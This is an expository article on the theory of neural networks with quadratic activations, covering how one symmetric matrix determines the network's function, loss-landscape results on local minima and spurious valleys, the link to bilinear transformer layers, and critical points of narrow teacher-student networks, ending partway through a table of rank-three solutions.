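# Neural networks with quadratic activations: what is proved about training and generalization, and what it says about bilinear transformers

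## What a quadratic network computes and how a bilinear layer is related to it

A quadratic network is a neural network with one hidden layer whose units each square a weighted sum of the inputs. Most networks in use apply a different nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard way to train a network is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a set of examples. For most networks, researchers don't know in general when gradient descent reaches the best possible fit, which of the many possible solutions it ends at, or how many examples it needs. These questions are much easier for quadratic networks, because a single symmetric matrix determines the function that a quadratic network with one output computes.

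Theorists have long used quadratic networks as a test case. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, have more recently studied the closely related bilinear layer, which multiplies two weighted sums instead of squaring one. Bilinear layers perform well in language models, so it matters how much of the theory of quadratic networks applies to them.

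### From neurons to a matrix

Let the input x consist of d numbers and let the network have k hidden units, or neurons. Unit i has a weight vector wᵢ. It computes the weighted sum wᵢ·x, squares it and passes the result on with an output weight aᵢ, so that the network computes

f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)² + a₂(w₂·x)² + … + aₖ(wₖ·x)².

A single square (w·x)² equals xᵀ(wwᵀ)x, where wwᵀ is the d by d table of all products of two entries of w. Adding up the units gives

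f(x) = xᵀSx, with S = a₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + aₖwₖwₖᵀ = Wᵀ diag(a) W.

Here W has the weight vectors as its rows, diag(a) is the diagonal matrix of output weights, and S is the network matrix. *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (2017) already writes the training loss in this form. Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020), in *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks*, state that S therefore completely determines the network's output for any input. S has only d(d+1)/2 free entries, even if the network has thousands of neurons.

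The output is quadratic in x and linear in S. Fitting S directly is therefore ordinary linear regression, with the products of pairs of inputs as the regressors. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that for k = d, one can solve that regression and then recover a set of weights from the solution. Gradient descent instead updates W and a. The problem is not convex in those variables, so convexity no longer guarantees that going downhill leads to the lowest loss. Much of the theory is about how the regression in S relates to the nonconvex problem in W and a.

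This simplicity restricts the network to a narrow range of functions. The output is the same for x and −x, doubling the input quadruples the output, and adding neurons never produces a cubic term. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) appends a constant 1 to the input, which adds linear and constant terms but keeps the degree at two.

### One matrix, many networks

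An eigenvector of S is a direction that S only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A symmetric matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length one, with real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, and along them the function splits into separate squares:

f(x) = λ₁(v₁·x)² + … + λ_d(v_d·x)².

The rank of S is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, which is also the number of independent input directions that affect the network's output. If no eigenvalue is negative, S is positive semidefinite and the output is never negative.

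The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) represents the function 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂². It has eigenvalue 3 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1). Two neurons with output weight 1 compute this function if they point along the eigenvectors and have the right lengths, which makes them (√(3/2), √(3/2)) and (1/√2, −1/√2). The neurons (√2, 1/√2) and (0, √(3/2)) also compute it, because their squares, 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + ½x₂² and (3/2)x₂², add up to the same function. A 30-degree rotation that mixes the two neurons with each other turns the first pair into the second, apart from the sign of one neuron, which squaring removes. Rotating by any other angle also gives a pair that computes the function. The three neurons (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) compute it too, since x₁² + x₂² + (x₁+x₂)² expands to the same expression. Someone who read this last network neuron by neuron would report a detector for each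 input and one for their sum, while someone who read the first network would report one detector for the sum and one for the difference. Testing the networks on more inputs couldn't show which reading is right, because their outputs are always the same.

The network's outputs across all inputs determine S. *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019) gives a short proof. If two networks with matrices S and S′ agree everywhere, then xᵀ(S − S′)x is zero for every x. When x is an eigenvector of S − S′, this implies that its eigenvalue is zero. Every eigenvalue is therefore zero, so S = S′. If both networks have k neurons and all output weights are 1, the neurons of one are a rotation of the neurons of the other, possibly combined with a reflection.

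When the output weights have both signs, a neuron w₁ with output weight 1 and a neuron w₂ with output weight −1 can both grow without limit without changing the function, because the increases in their squares cancel. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, count k(k−1)/2 independent ways of mixing k neurons that leave the function unchanged. They also show that squaring is a special case. If the units take third or higher powers, then below a certain width, and apart from a few exceptional sizes, for almost every choice of weights the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling the neurons.

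When two eigenvalues are equal, even the eigenvectors are not uniquely determined, because any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span serve equally well. This is common in theoretical work, because theorists often build target functions from neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long.

### What width and signs allow

Each neuron adds a matrix of rank one, so the matrix of a network with k neurons has rank at most k. Conversely, a matrix of rank r needs only r neurons. Each neuron uses a unit eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue as its input weights and that eigenvalue as its output weight. Making the network wider than d neurons therefore doesn't let it compute any new functions, though it may still affect training.

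When k < d, the cap on the rank makes the set of reachable matrices non-convex. For example, a network with one neuron can compute x₁² or x₂², but not their average, whose matrix has rank two. The regression problem is therefore no longer convex, so wide and narrow networks need different theorems.

The signs of the output weights also limit S, which has at most p positive and q negative eigenvalues if p of the weights are positive and q are negative. If all the output weights are positive, S is positive semidefinite, however many neurons there are. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, analyse a network of this kind, which cannot represent a target with a negative eigenvalue. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, illustrate the effect of the signs with two neurons. If the signs are equal, the inputs with a given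 output form an ellipse in the plane of the neurons, and the sum acts as a rough detector for "w₁ and w₂". If the signs are opposite, those inputs form a hyperbola, and the sum acts as a rough detector for "w₁ and not w₂".

### The vocabulary of training

Training minimizes a loss, usually the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers on n examples. The loss landscape is this loss as a function of all the weights. Its main features appear even in a network with one input and one neuron. If the correct answer is x², the target matrix is the number 1. The network computes aw²x², and its loss is proportional to (1 − aw²)².

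Every point with aw² = 1 is a global minimum. At a = 1, w = 0, the gradient is zero, but the loss curves downward in w, so a small change of w in either direction lowers it. This point is a strict saddle, and descent can escape from it. At a = −1, w = 0, the gradient is also zero, but every small change leaves aw² at zero or makes it negative, so the loss cannot fall. This point is a bad local minimum, meaning that its loss is higher than at the global minima. Kazemipour and colleagues use the same construction to show that bad local minima exist at any width if the output weights are also trained.

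One can still escape the bad minimum in the example without raising the loss. While w stays at zero, a can move from −1 to 1 without changing the loss, and from there w can grow and the loss can fall. The example has no spurious valley, meaning a connected region of low loss that contains no global minimum and that one cannot leave without raising the loss. This guarantees that a path down exists, but not that gradient descent will find it, since gradient descent started at a = −1, w = 0 has zero gradient and stays there. Conversely, Arjevani and colleagues note that a spurious valley can contain no minimum, if its loss keeps decreasing as the parameters go to infinity.

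In the teacher-student setup, a fixed network, the teacher, labels the data, and another network, the student, trains on those labels. Because the true function is known, theorists can measure exactly how far the student is from it. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026), both networks are quadratic, and the teacher's neurons are perpendicular and of equal length, which is the case of coinciding eigenvalues described above. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, study when the student finds the teacher's matrix. They state that they do not aim to recover the teacher's individual neurons, given the rotation freedom.

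Finally, weight decay adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. When the output weights are fixed at 1, this sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of S. The penalty then depends only on S, so it doesn't favor any one of the many sets of neurons that compute the same function. For all three networks in the example above, the sum of the squared weights is 4.

### From bilinear layers to squared units

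A bilinear layer applies two matrices L and R to its input, multiplies the results entry by entry and applies an output matrix P:

P((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where ⊙ stands for the entrywise product. L and R have k rows each, lᵢ and rᵢ, and P has m rows, one for each output. The layer is a simplified form of the gated linear unit, a common component of transformers, the networks behind today's language models. The usual version passes one of the two factors through a further nonlinear function, and the bilinear layer leaves that function out. The loss in performance seems to be small. Riggs, in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained language models of about 500 million parameters and found the bilinear layer about level with SwiGLU, the gated unit in many leading models.

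To see what such a layer computes, choose one output direction, for instance the direction in a language model that makes a particular next word more likely. Along it the layer produces a weighted sum of products, c₁(l₁·x)(r₁·x) + … + cₖ(lₖ·x)(rₖ·x), where P and the chosen direction fix the coefficients cᵢ. This is again a quadratic form, xᵀBx, with

B = ½ Σ cᵢ(lᵢrᵢᵀ + rᵢlᵢᵀ).

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls such a matrix an interaction matrix, because its entries determine how each pair of inputs combines to give the chosen output. Only the symmetric part of the matrix affects the output, since the entries at (p, q) and (q, p) multiply the same product of two inputs and so matter only through their sum. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add the converse, so two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when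 their symmetrized weights agree.

B plays the part that S plays for a quadratic network, and an old identity makes the connection exact:

(u·x)(v·x) = ¼[((u+v)·x)² − ((u−v)·x)²].

Each bilinear unit cᵢ(lᵢᵀx)(rᵢᵀx) is the sum of two squared units, one with weight vector lᵢ + rᵢ and output weight cᵢ/4, the other with weight vector lᵢ − rᵢ and output weight −cᵢ/4. A layer of k bilinear units is therefore a quadratic network of 2k squared units whose output weights come in pairs of equal magnitude and opposite sign. Conversely, a squared unit is a bilinear unit with lᵢ = rᵢ. *Training Quantized Neural Networks to Global Optimality via Semidefinite Programming* (Bartan and Pilanci, 2021) makes the same reduction with an identity that needs three squares for each product.

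The simplest bilinear unit, x₁x₂, has an interaction matrix with eigenvalues ½ and −½. A bilinear unit generally has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so k units together can reach rank 2k but never have more than k positive eigenvalues. The example matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 1 still takes two bilinear units because both eigenvalues are positive. Results that assume all output weights are positive, and therefore a positive semidefinite matrix, do not transfer to bilinear layers without further argument.

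With one output and fixed cᵢ, the bilinear layer and the quadratic network also train in the same way. Replacing lᵢ and rᵢ with their sum and difference is, up to a constant factor, a rotation of weight space combined with a reflection, which does not affect plain gradient descent or weight decay. If P is trained as well, the match is no longer exact, because the two output weights in each pair must then change together. With m outputs, m quadratic forms share one set of hidden units, and a theorem about a single matrix S does not cover that case.

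### Three meanings of "tractable"

Researchers often call bilinear layers and their quadratic relatives mathematically tractable. They do not all mean the same thing by it.

"Tractable" sometimes means that the computation is easy to write down. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) recommends these layers as "mathematically much easier to analyze" because linear operations and one fixed array of coefficients express them exactly. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the contribution of tensor methods to interpretability as description. A single layer is clearly tractable in this sense, since the formula for B is enough to write it down, but this implies nothing about training.

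The penalty used in training can determine whether an algorithm can find the best weights for a quadratic network in reasonable time. Bartan and Pilanci recall an earlier result for networks whose units apply a quadratic polynomial. If the weight vectors have length one and the penalty is on the absolute size of the output weights, an algorithm finds the global optimum in polynomial time. If ordinary weight decay replaces that penalty, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every instance.

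The most ambitious meaning is that one can predict what the network will learn. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses "analytically tractable" for models whose course of training one can calculate, and Sharkey hoped that bilinear layers would eventually let researchers predict which circuits emerge. The assumptions behind such claims need close examination. For example, *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) derives that the components of a bilinear model's learned matrix develop independently. But for this derivation, the paper defines the loss as the distance between the learned matrix and the target matrix, without using training examples, and assumes that the learned matrix lines up with the target's components from the start.

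A network can be tractable in some of these senses but not others. The two-input example has an exact formula and an optimum that is easy to find, but its individual neurons are still unpredictable. So three questions apply to each of the nine cases, from the wide network with one output to the bilinear transformer: can we write down what the network computes, does gradient descent reach the best fit, and can we predict the solution it finds?

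## Training a wide network with one output: why every local minimum is global

Theorists understand quadratic networks best when they have a single output and at least as many neurons as inputs. Such a network can represent any quadratic form if its output weights can take either sign. The loss is convex in the network matrix S but not in the weights, so gradient descent could still get stuck. If the output weights stay fixed and training changes only the input weights W, a wide enough network has no bad local minima. If training changes both, bad local minima exist at every width, although there is always a path away from them along which the loss never increases.

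### Two theorems for fixed output weights

In *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (2017), Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee proved that for networks with k ≥ 2d neurons, every local minimum is global and every other point of zero gradient is a strict saddle. The theorem also requires that at least d of the fixed output weights are positive and at least d are negative, and that the loss is the average squared error. It holds for any inputs, any labels and any number of examples.

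A network with fixed output signs needs width 2d to represent every S. It needs d positive output weights in case the best S has d positive eigenvalues, and d negative ones in case it has d negative eigenvalues. If the signs could be chosen to suit a particular S, d neurons would be enough.

Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, halved the required width to k ≥ d by setting all output weights to 1. Their theorem has the same conclusion, again for any data, and also covers weight decay and any convex loss with two continuous derivatives, such as the logistic loss common in classification. They call the theorem a minor generalization of earlier work, which had covered only the squared loss or had needed k ≥ d + 1.

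This setup restricts S to positive semidefinite matrices, as Kazemipour and colleagues point out. The global minimum is the best fit among the functions this network can compute, and that fit may be poor. Suppose the correct answer is −x² and the network has one input, one neuron and output weight 1. The best weight is w = 0. The theorem still holds and gradient descent finds this global minimum, but the trained network predicts zero for every input.

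### The proof

The proof is short when the output weights all equal 1, in which case S = WᵀW. Let F(S) be the loss as a function of S, including weight decay, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the diagonal entries of S. F is convex because the network's output is linear in S.

Let G be the gradient of F with respect to S. This is a symmetric d by d matrix. For the squared error (with the usual factor ½),

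G = (1/n) Σ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ + (λ/2) I,

where rᵢ is the prediction minus the label on example i. G has a concrete meaning. Adding a small new neuron that points along v adds a small multiple of vvᵀ to S, and the loss then changes at the rate vᵀGv. If vᵀGv is negative, a new neuron along v would help.

**Step 1.** By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is 2WG. Where this is zero, WG = 0, so G maps every neuron's weight vector to zero.

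**Step 2.** Suppose W has rank d. Then the neurons' weight vectors span the input space, so G sends every vector to zero, which means G = 0. A convex function with zero gradient is at its minimum.

**Step 3.** Suppose instead that W has rank below d. There are at least d neurons, so their weight vectors are linearly dependent. Some numbers u₁, …, uₖ, whose squares sum to 1, satisfy u₁w₁ + … + uₖwₖ = 0. Now choose any direction v and move each neuron from wᵢ to wᵢ + t·uᵢ·v. The terms proportional to t cancel, and S becomes

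S + t²vvᵀ.

For small t, the loss changes by about t²·vᵀGv. If vᵀGv is negative for some v, the loss curves downward and the point is a strict saddle. At a local minimum, therefore, vᵀGv is at least zero for every v, so G is positive semidefinite.

This step uses the rotation freedom from the previous section. Because the weight vectors are linearly dependent, one can rotate the neurons into each other, without changing the function, until one has zero weights. One can then move that neuron's weights away from zero in any direction.

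**Step 4.** Let T be any other positive semidefinite matrix. A convex function lies above its tangent, so

F(T) ≥ F(S) + tr(GT) − tr(GS),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The last term is zero because WG = 0. The term tr(GT) is at least zero because both matrices are positive semidefinite. Hence F(T) ≥ F(S), and no network with output weights of 1 does better, however wide it is.

The argument works with or without weight decay. For k > d, Step 2 is unnecessary, because more than d vectors in d dimensions are always linearly dependent. Step 2 lowers the required width from d + 1 to d.

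The two-input example from the previous section shows what a strict saddle looks like. The target is that example's matrix, which has eigenvalue 3 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1). For simplicity, the loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of S and those of the target. If two neurons are both at (√3/2, √3/2), S matches the target's eigenvalue 3 but has eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1) instead of 1. The gradient there is zero and the loss is ½.

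The unused combination here is the first neuron minus the second. Moving the first neuron a distance t along (1, −1) and the second the same distance in the opposite direction lowers the loss to ½(1 − 2t²)². At t = 1/√2 the loss is zero, and the neurons are at about (1.37, 0.37) and (0.37, 1.37).

Gradient descent doesn't find this escape if the two neurons start out identical, because they always receive identical updates. But such starting points have zero volume in the space of weights. This is why people usually say that gradient descent from a *random* start converges to a global minimum when all local minima are global and all saddles are strict.

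### Both signs, and the bilinear layer

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues use the same idea for output weights of both signs, without weight decay. If either the positive or the negative neurons span the input space, G = 0 as in Step 2. Otherwise each group contains an unused combination. Growing the unused combination of positive neurons adds a positive multiple of t²vvᵀ to S, so a local minimum needs vᵀGv ≥ 0. Growing the negative one subtracts a positive multiple of t²vvᵀ, so a local minimum also needs vᵀGv ≤ 0. Both conditions can hold for every v only if G = 0, and then S has the lowest training loss of any symmetric matrix. The argument also works with weight decay and other smooth convex losses if one treats the positive and negative neurons as two separate matrices and applies the four steps to each.

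This version of the theorem also applies to bilinear layers with one output, because each bilinear unit is equivalent to two squared units with output weights of opposite sign. A bilinear layer with at least d units and fixed nonzero output coefficients therefore meets the theorem's conditions, and all its local minima are global. Du and Lee's theorem does not apply to this layer, because half of the output weights are negative. A real transformer has many outputs and a trainable output matrix, so neither theorem covers it.

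### Fewer neurons when there are few examples

For an image with thousands of pixels, k ≥ d is a demanding condition. Du and Lee have a second theorem, for networks with k < d, that replaces it with

k(k+1)/2 > n,

or roughly k > √(2n). With 1,000 inputs and 5,000 examples, 100 neurons satisfy this condition, while the first theorem needs 1,000. The output weights are again 1, and the loss is again smooth and convex with weight decay.

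This theorem applies to a slightly altered loss. Du and Lee add tr(CS) to the original loss, where C is a random positive semidefinite matrix that can be as small as one likes. With probability 1, every local minimum of the altered loss is global and every saddle is strict. Its global minimum is nearly as good as the original's, and the difference shrinks in proportion to the size of C. The proof depends on this perturbation, which the paper's abstract doesn't mention.

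The proof counts dimensions to show that the neurons are linearly dependent at every point of zero gradient, so that Steps 3 and 4 apply. Suppose the k neurons were independent at such a point. Then G, which is symmetric and sends every neuron to zero, would have a null space of dimension at least k. This imposes k(k+1)/2 conditions on the entries of G. The data terms in G provide only n adjustable numbers for meeting these conditions, namely the coefficients of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. If n is smaller than k(k+1)/2, C must satisfy the remaining conditions, and a randomly drawn C has zero probability of doing so.

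Even smaller networks succeed in experiments. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues generated 100 examples with 20 inputs each from random teachers, ran gradient descent from ten random starts for each teacher, and counted a success only if all ten runs reached a global minimum. The success rate passed one half between five and six neurons, whereas their theorem requires 40 and the condition k(k+1)/2 > n requires 14. A network of that width has about 110 input weights, slightly more than the number of examples. When they fixed five neurons and varied the number of inputs, the rate passed one half at about 25 inputs, or 127 weights. The experiments suggest that the theorems' conditions, though sufficient, are far from necessary for typical random data. Networks narrower than d that learn from plentiful data need a different analysis, covered in the next section.

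### What goes wrong when the output weights train too

The proof fails when training changes all the weights, as it does in practice. Steps 1 to 3 need neurons whose signs are known in advance, but if the output weights can change, they may all have the wrong sign.

In the one-neuron example from the previous section, where the network computes aw²x² and the target is x², the point a = −1, w = 0 is a bad local minimum. Many starting points lead gradient descent there, whereas it would reach a strict saddle only by bad luck.

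Take the loss to be ½(1 − aw²)² and write r = aw² − 1 for the error. Under gradient flow, the idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a changes at the rate −rw² and w at the rate −2raw. It follows that a² and w²/2 change at the same rate, so the quantity

a² − w²/2

keeps its initial value throughout training. If that value is positive, a² can never fall to zero, and a can never change sign.

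For example, if training starts at a = −1 and w = 1, the conserved quantity is 0.5, so a stays negative. The best possible output with a negative a is zero, so training shrinks w to zero while a approaches −0.71. If training starts at a = −0.5 and w = 1 instead, the conserved quantity is −0.25, so w cannot reach zero but a can cross it. The output weight a rises, turns positive and settles near 0.69, with w near 1.20, where the fit is exact.

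The same failure occurs with any number of inputs and neurons. Arjevani and colleagues show that aᵢ² − ‖wᵢ‖²/2 keeps its initial value for every neuron i, whatever the data, as long as the loss is a smooth function of S. Suppose the target is positive for every nonzero input, every output weight starts negative, and this quantity starts positive for every neuron. Then all the output weights stay negative, and the network never produces a positive output. Gradient flow either diverges or ends at a minimum that isn't global. These starting points fill a region of positive volume, so a random start lands in it with positive probability, however wide the network is.

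That probability falls quickly with width, because every neuron must have the wrong sign and a large enough output weight. With one input and with a and w drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, a single neuron meets both conditions with probability 0.30. The probability that ten neurons all meet them is about seven in a million. Arjevani and colleagues conclude that the landscape never becomes trivial, but that favourable starting points become more likely as the network widens.

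Weight decay makes this problem worse, although it was harmless when the output weights were fixed. Each term of S is a product of one output weight and two input weights, so the data term is almost flat near the origin. The penalty grows with the square of the weights and dominates there, which makes the origin a strict local minimum at any width. In the one-neuron example, with the loss (1 − aw²)² + 0.1(a² + w²), the origin has loss 1 and every small step away from it raises the loss, but the point a = 0.79, w = 1.12 has a loss of only 0.19. Du and Lee's result for weight decay therefore depends on fixing the output weights.

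### A way out always exists

Without weight decay, the bad minima in these examples are flat, which is why they can exist without spurious valleys. In the one-neuron example, a can change sign without affecting the loss while w is zero, as explained in the previous section. Gradient descent never follows this path, because while a is negative, any small displacement in w shrinks back to zero.

*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) proves that the loss has no spurious valleys if it is the squared error, the network has one output and at least 2d + 1 neurons, and all the weights are trainable. The data can follow any distribution, including a finite set of examples.

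The proof constructs, from any starting point, a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises. It first rearranges the neurons without changing S. To do this, it rescales them so that every output weight is 1, −1 or 0. Since there are more than 2d neurons, more than d can be given the same sign, and their input weight vectors are linearly dependent. Rotating these vectors into each other makes one of them zero. That neuron's output weight can then move to zero without changing S, after which its input weights can be changed to point along an eigenvector of S. Repeating this gives a network in which at most d neurons, one for each eigenvector, contribute to the output.

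In the second stage, the idle neurons rotate to align with the eigenvectors of the best possible matrix while their output weights stay at zero. The old output weights then shrink to zero while the new ones move from zero to their final values, so S moves in a straight line to the optimum. The loss never rises along this line because it is convex in S.

Venturi and colleagues also show that this result is unusual. For the ReLU, smooth relatives of the sigmoid, and other common nonlinear functions that are not polynomials and never go negative, at any width some distribution of data creates spurious valleys. For quadratic networks, they find such distributions only when k is at most d − 1. They suspected that a more elaborate proof would settle the widths between d − 1 and 2d + 1, but in 2020 Kazemipour and colleagues still listed those widths, d to 2d, as an open question.

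Arjevani and colleagues proved in 2025 that a one-output quadratic network with k ≥ d has no spurious valleys for any loss that is a smooth convex function of S. The bound is tight, since they also show that for every k < d some convex loss has both bad minima and spurious valleys. This happens because the matrices of rank at most k do not form a convex set.

Their proof does not need the spare neurons. It uses the fact that a straight line between two symmetric matrices almost never passes through a matrix with two equal eigenvalues, just as a typical line in three-dimensional space misses a given curve. While the eigenvalues stay distinct, both they and the eigenvectors change continuously along the line, so the weights can change continuously to match. If there were a spurious valley, the weights could follow such a line from a matrix inside it to one close to the optimum without the loss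 rising above its starting value, which contradicts the definition of a spurious valley.

The same paper gives a simple test of whether training has succeeded. When k ≥ d, if training without weight decay stops at a point where S has full rank, the fit is the best possible. As in Step 2, the neurons then span the input space, so a zero gradient in W forces G = 0. If S has lower rank, the test is inconclusive, because the best matrix may itself have low rank.

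Kazemipour and colleagues change the loss by adding the term α‖x‖² to the network's output, where α is another trainable number. For k ≥ d this doesn't enlarge the set of functions the network can compute, since ‖x‖² is itself a quadratic form. They prove that gradient descent with small enough steps then reaches a global minimum on its own with probability 1 from a random start, even though the output weights are trainable.

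The new term works because G is positive or negative semidefinite, with probability 1 over the random start, at the points where training gets stuck. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero forces the diagonal entries of G to sum to zero. A semidefinite matrix whose diagonal sums to zero is the zero matrix, so G = 0 and the fit is the best possible. Another option is to add a strong penalty that pushes the neurons' weight vectors to be perpendicular and of length one, which keeps them away from zero. The penalty still allows the best fit, because the eigenvectors of the best matrix incur no penalty.

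### Speed and test error

None of these landscape theorems bounds the training time. A strict saddle has a direction of negative curvature, but the curvature may be tiny. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues note that their main theorem gives no explicit convergence guarantee for this reason. Even with strong curvature, the time depends on the starting point. In the example with two identical neurons, a small perturbation along (1, −1) grows exponentially under gradient flow. The smaller the perturbation, the longer the neurons stay near the saddle, so no single time limit holds for all starting points. Du and Lee cite an earlier result that gradient descent can take exponential time to escape saddle points.

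Soltanolkotabi and colleagues do obtain a guarantee in a narrower setting. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels come from a quadratic teacher whose output weights all have the same sign, and the student has more than d neurons with equal output weights of that sign. The number of examples must lie between a constant times d log d and a constant times d². With high probability, the loss is then small at every point where the gradient is small and no direction curves strongly downward. Several algorithms, including gradient descent with added noise, can find such a point in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the required error shrinks. This guarantee requires a teacher that the student can match, whereas the landscape theorem holds for any labels.

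The guarantee of no spurious valleys is weaker still. Venturi and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not establish how gradient descent performs without such valleys, and the one-neuron example confirms that gradient descent can fail in that case.

The theorems also cover only the training loss, and a wide quadratic network can reach a low training loss by fitting noise. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their main theorem and for almost all inputs, the global minimum has zero loss for any labels when d ≤ n ≤ d(d+1)/2. At a global minimum without weight decay, the sum of rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ is zero. For up to d(d+1)/2 typical inputs, the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ are linearly independent, so every error rᵢ must be zero.

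With 20 inputs, the limit is 210 examples. The group trained quadratic networks with 20 inputs on 100 randomly labeled examples, and gradient descent drove the training error to zero once the network was wide enough. The labels had no pattern, so fitting them exactly could not help predict new ones. Below 210 examples, many matrices fit the training data exactly but give different answers on new inputs. The landscape theorems guarantee that gradient descent can reach one of these matrices, but they do not determine which. Du and Lee also bound the test error, but that bound comes from weight decay, not from the shape of the landscape.

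## Training a narrow network on a known target: the exact low-rank solutions

A quadratic network with fewer hidden units than inputs can usually represent only part of its target, no matter how many examples it is trained on. The proof that a wide network has no bad local minima relies on spare neurons, which a narrow network may lack. But if the target and the input distribution are known, one can often list every point where training could stop.

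The teacher computes xᵀTx for a symmetric d by d matrix T. The student has r hidden units, with r < d, so it computes xᵀSx for a symmetric matrix S of rank at most r. With unlimited training examples, the loss is the average of (xᵀAx)² over the input distribution, where A = S − T. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the matrix of rank at most r that is closest to T, where the input distribution determines how distance is measured.

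### How the data set the distance

Expanding (xᵀAx)² gives a sum of terms, each a product of two entries of A and four coordinates of x. The loss therefore depends on the input distribution only through its fourth moments, the averages of these products of four coordinates. Arjevani and colleagues use this to treat a change of data as a change in how distance between matrices is measured.

The most familiar distance is based on ‖A‖², the sum of the squared entries of A. Independent standard normal inputs give a slightly different one:

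loss = 2‖A‖² + (tr A)².

The trace appears because tr A is the average of xᵀAx, the amount by which the student's output exceeds the teacher's. With two inputs, the error matrix diag(1, −1) gives a loss of 4, while diag(1, 1) gives a loss of 8. Both have the same ‖A‖², but the errors in the second have the same sign, so they never cancel.

### Which eigenvectors the student keeps

For the distance ‖A‖², the answer comes from a theorem that Eckart and Young published in 1936. Suppose the eigenvalues of T are distinct and nonzero. The gradient with respect to S is proportional to A, so at a critical point (a point of zero gradient) A sends every neuron's weight vector to zero. S and T therefore agree on the space that the weight vectors span. S maps this space into itself, so T does too, and eigenvectors of T must span it. A critical point of rank r keeps r of the teacher's eigenvectors, with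 their eigenvalues, and drops the rest. There are "d choose r" ways to do this, or 10 for d = 5 and r = 3. The closest matrix keeps the r eigenvalues of largest absolute value.

Arjevani and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for Gaussian data. The student again keeps r eigenvectors of T exactly, but every kept eigenvalue shifts by the same amount,

c = D/(r + 2),

where D is the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. The formula follows from two equations. The gradient is now proportional to 2A + (tr A)I, and it must vanish on the space that the neurons span, so each kept eigenvalue changes by c = −(tr A)/2. The trace of A is also rc − D, because r eigenvalues rise by c and the others disappear. Combining the two gives the formula.

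The paper's example is a teacher with eigenvalues −4, −2, 1, 3 and 5 and a student with r = 3. If the student keeps −4, 3 and 5, the dropped eigenvalues, −2 and 1, add up to −1, so c is −0.2 and the student's eigenvalues are −4.2, 2.8 and 4.8. The shift reduces the loss from 2(4 + 1) + 1² = 11 to 10.4.

The shift partly compensates for a bias. Dropping −2 and 1 raises the student's average output by 1, and lowering the three kept eigenvalues by 0.2 each removes 0.6 of that. Removing all of it would distort the kept terms too much. If the student had a trainable constant, the constant would correct the whole bias and the eigenvalues would not shift.

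The Gaussian distance can also change which eigenvectors the student should keep. At a critical point the loss is twice the sum of the squared dropped eigenvalues, plus 2D²/(r + 2), where D is the sum of the dropped eigenvalues and r is the number kept. Suppose a teacher has eigenvalues −5, 4 and 3 and the student has one neuron. A student chosen by the Eckart–Young theorem would keep −5. With Gaussian data, keeping −5 gives a loss of 82.7, because the dropped 4 and 3 add up to a large bias, while keeping 4 gives 70.7. The best student's weights therefore contain no trace of the teacher's largest component.

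### Counting the ways down

To find out which critical points are minima, consider rotating one of the student's eigenvectors slightly, from a kept direction with teacher eigenvalue tᵢ toward a dropped direction with teacher eigenvalue tⱼ. The trace of S does not change. If sᵢ is the student's eigenvalue and θ the angle, the loss changes by

4sᵢ(tᵢ − tⱼ) sin²θ.

The loss falls when the dropped eigenvalue is larger than the kept one if sᵢ is positive, or smaller if sᵢ is negative. The number of pairs for which the loss falls is the number of independent downward directions. All other ways of changing S at fixed rank raise the loss. The same rule works for ‖A‖², where sᵢ = tᵢ.

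Applied to the paper's teacher, the two formulas give the full list of rank-three critical points:

| Teacher eigenvalues kept | Student eigenvalues | Loss | Downward directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, 3, 5 | −4.2, 2.8, 4.8 | 10.4 | 0 |
| −4, −2, 5 | −3.2, −1.2, 5.8 | 26.4 | 0 |
| −4, 1, 5 | −3.8, 1.2, 5.2 | 26.4 | 1 |
| −2, 3, 5 | −2.6, 2.4, 4.4 | 37.6 | 1 |
| −2, 1, 5 | −2.2, 0.8, 4.8 | 50.4 | 2 |
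| 1, 3, 5 | −0.2, 1.8, 3.8 | 54.4 | 2 |
| −4, 1, 3 | −3.4, 1.6, 3.6 | 61.6 | 2 |
| −4, −2, 3 | −2.8, −0.8, 4.2 | 66.4 | 1 |
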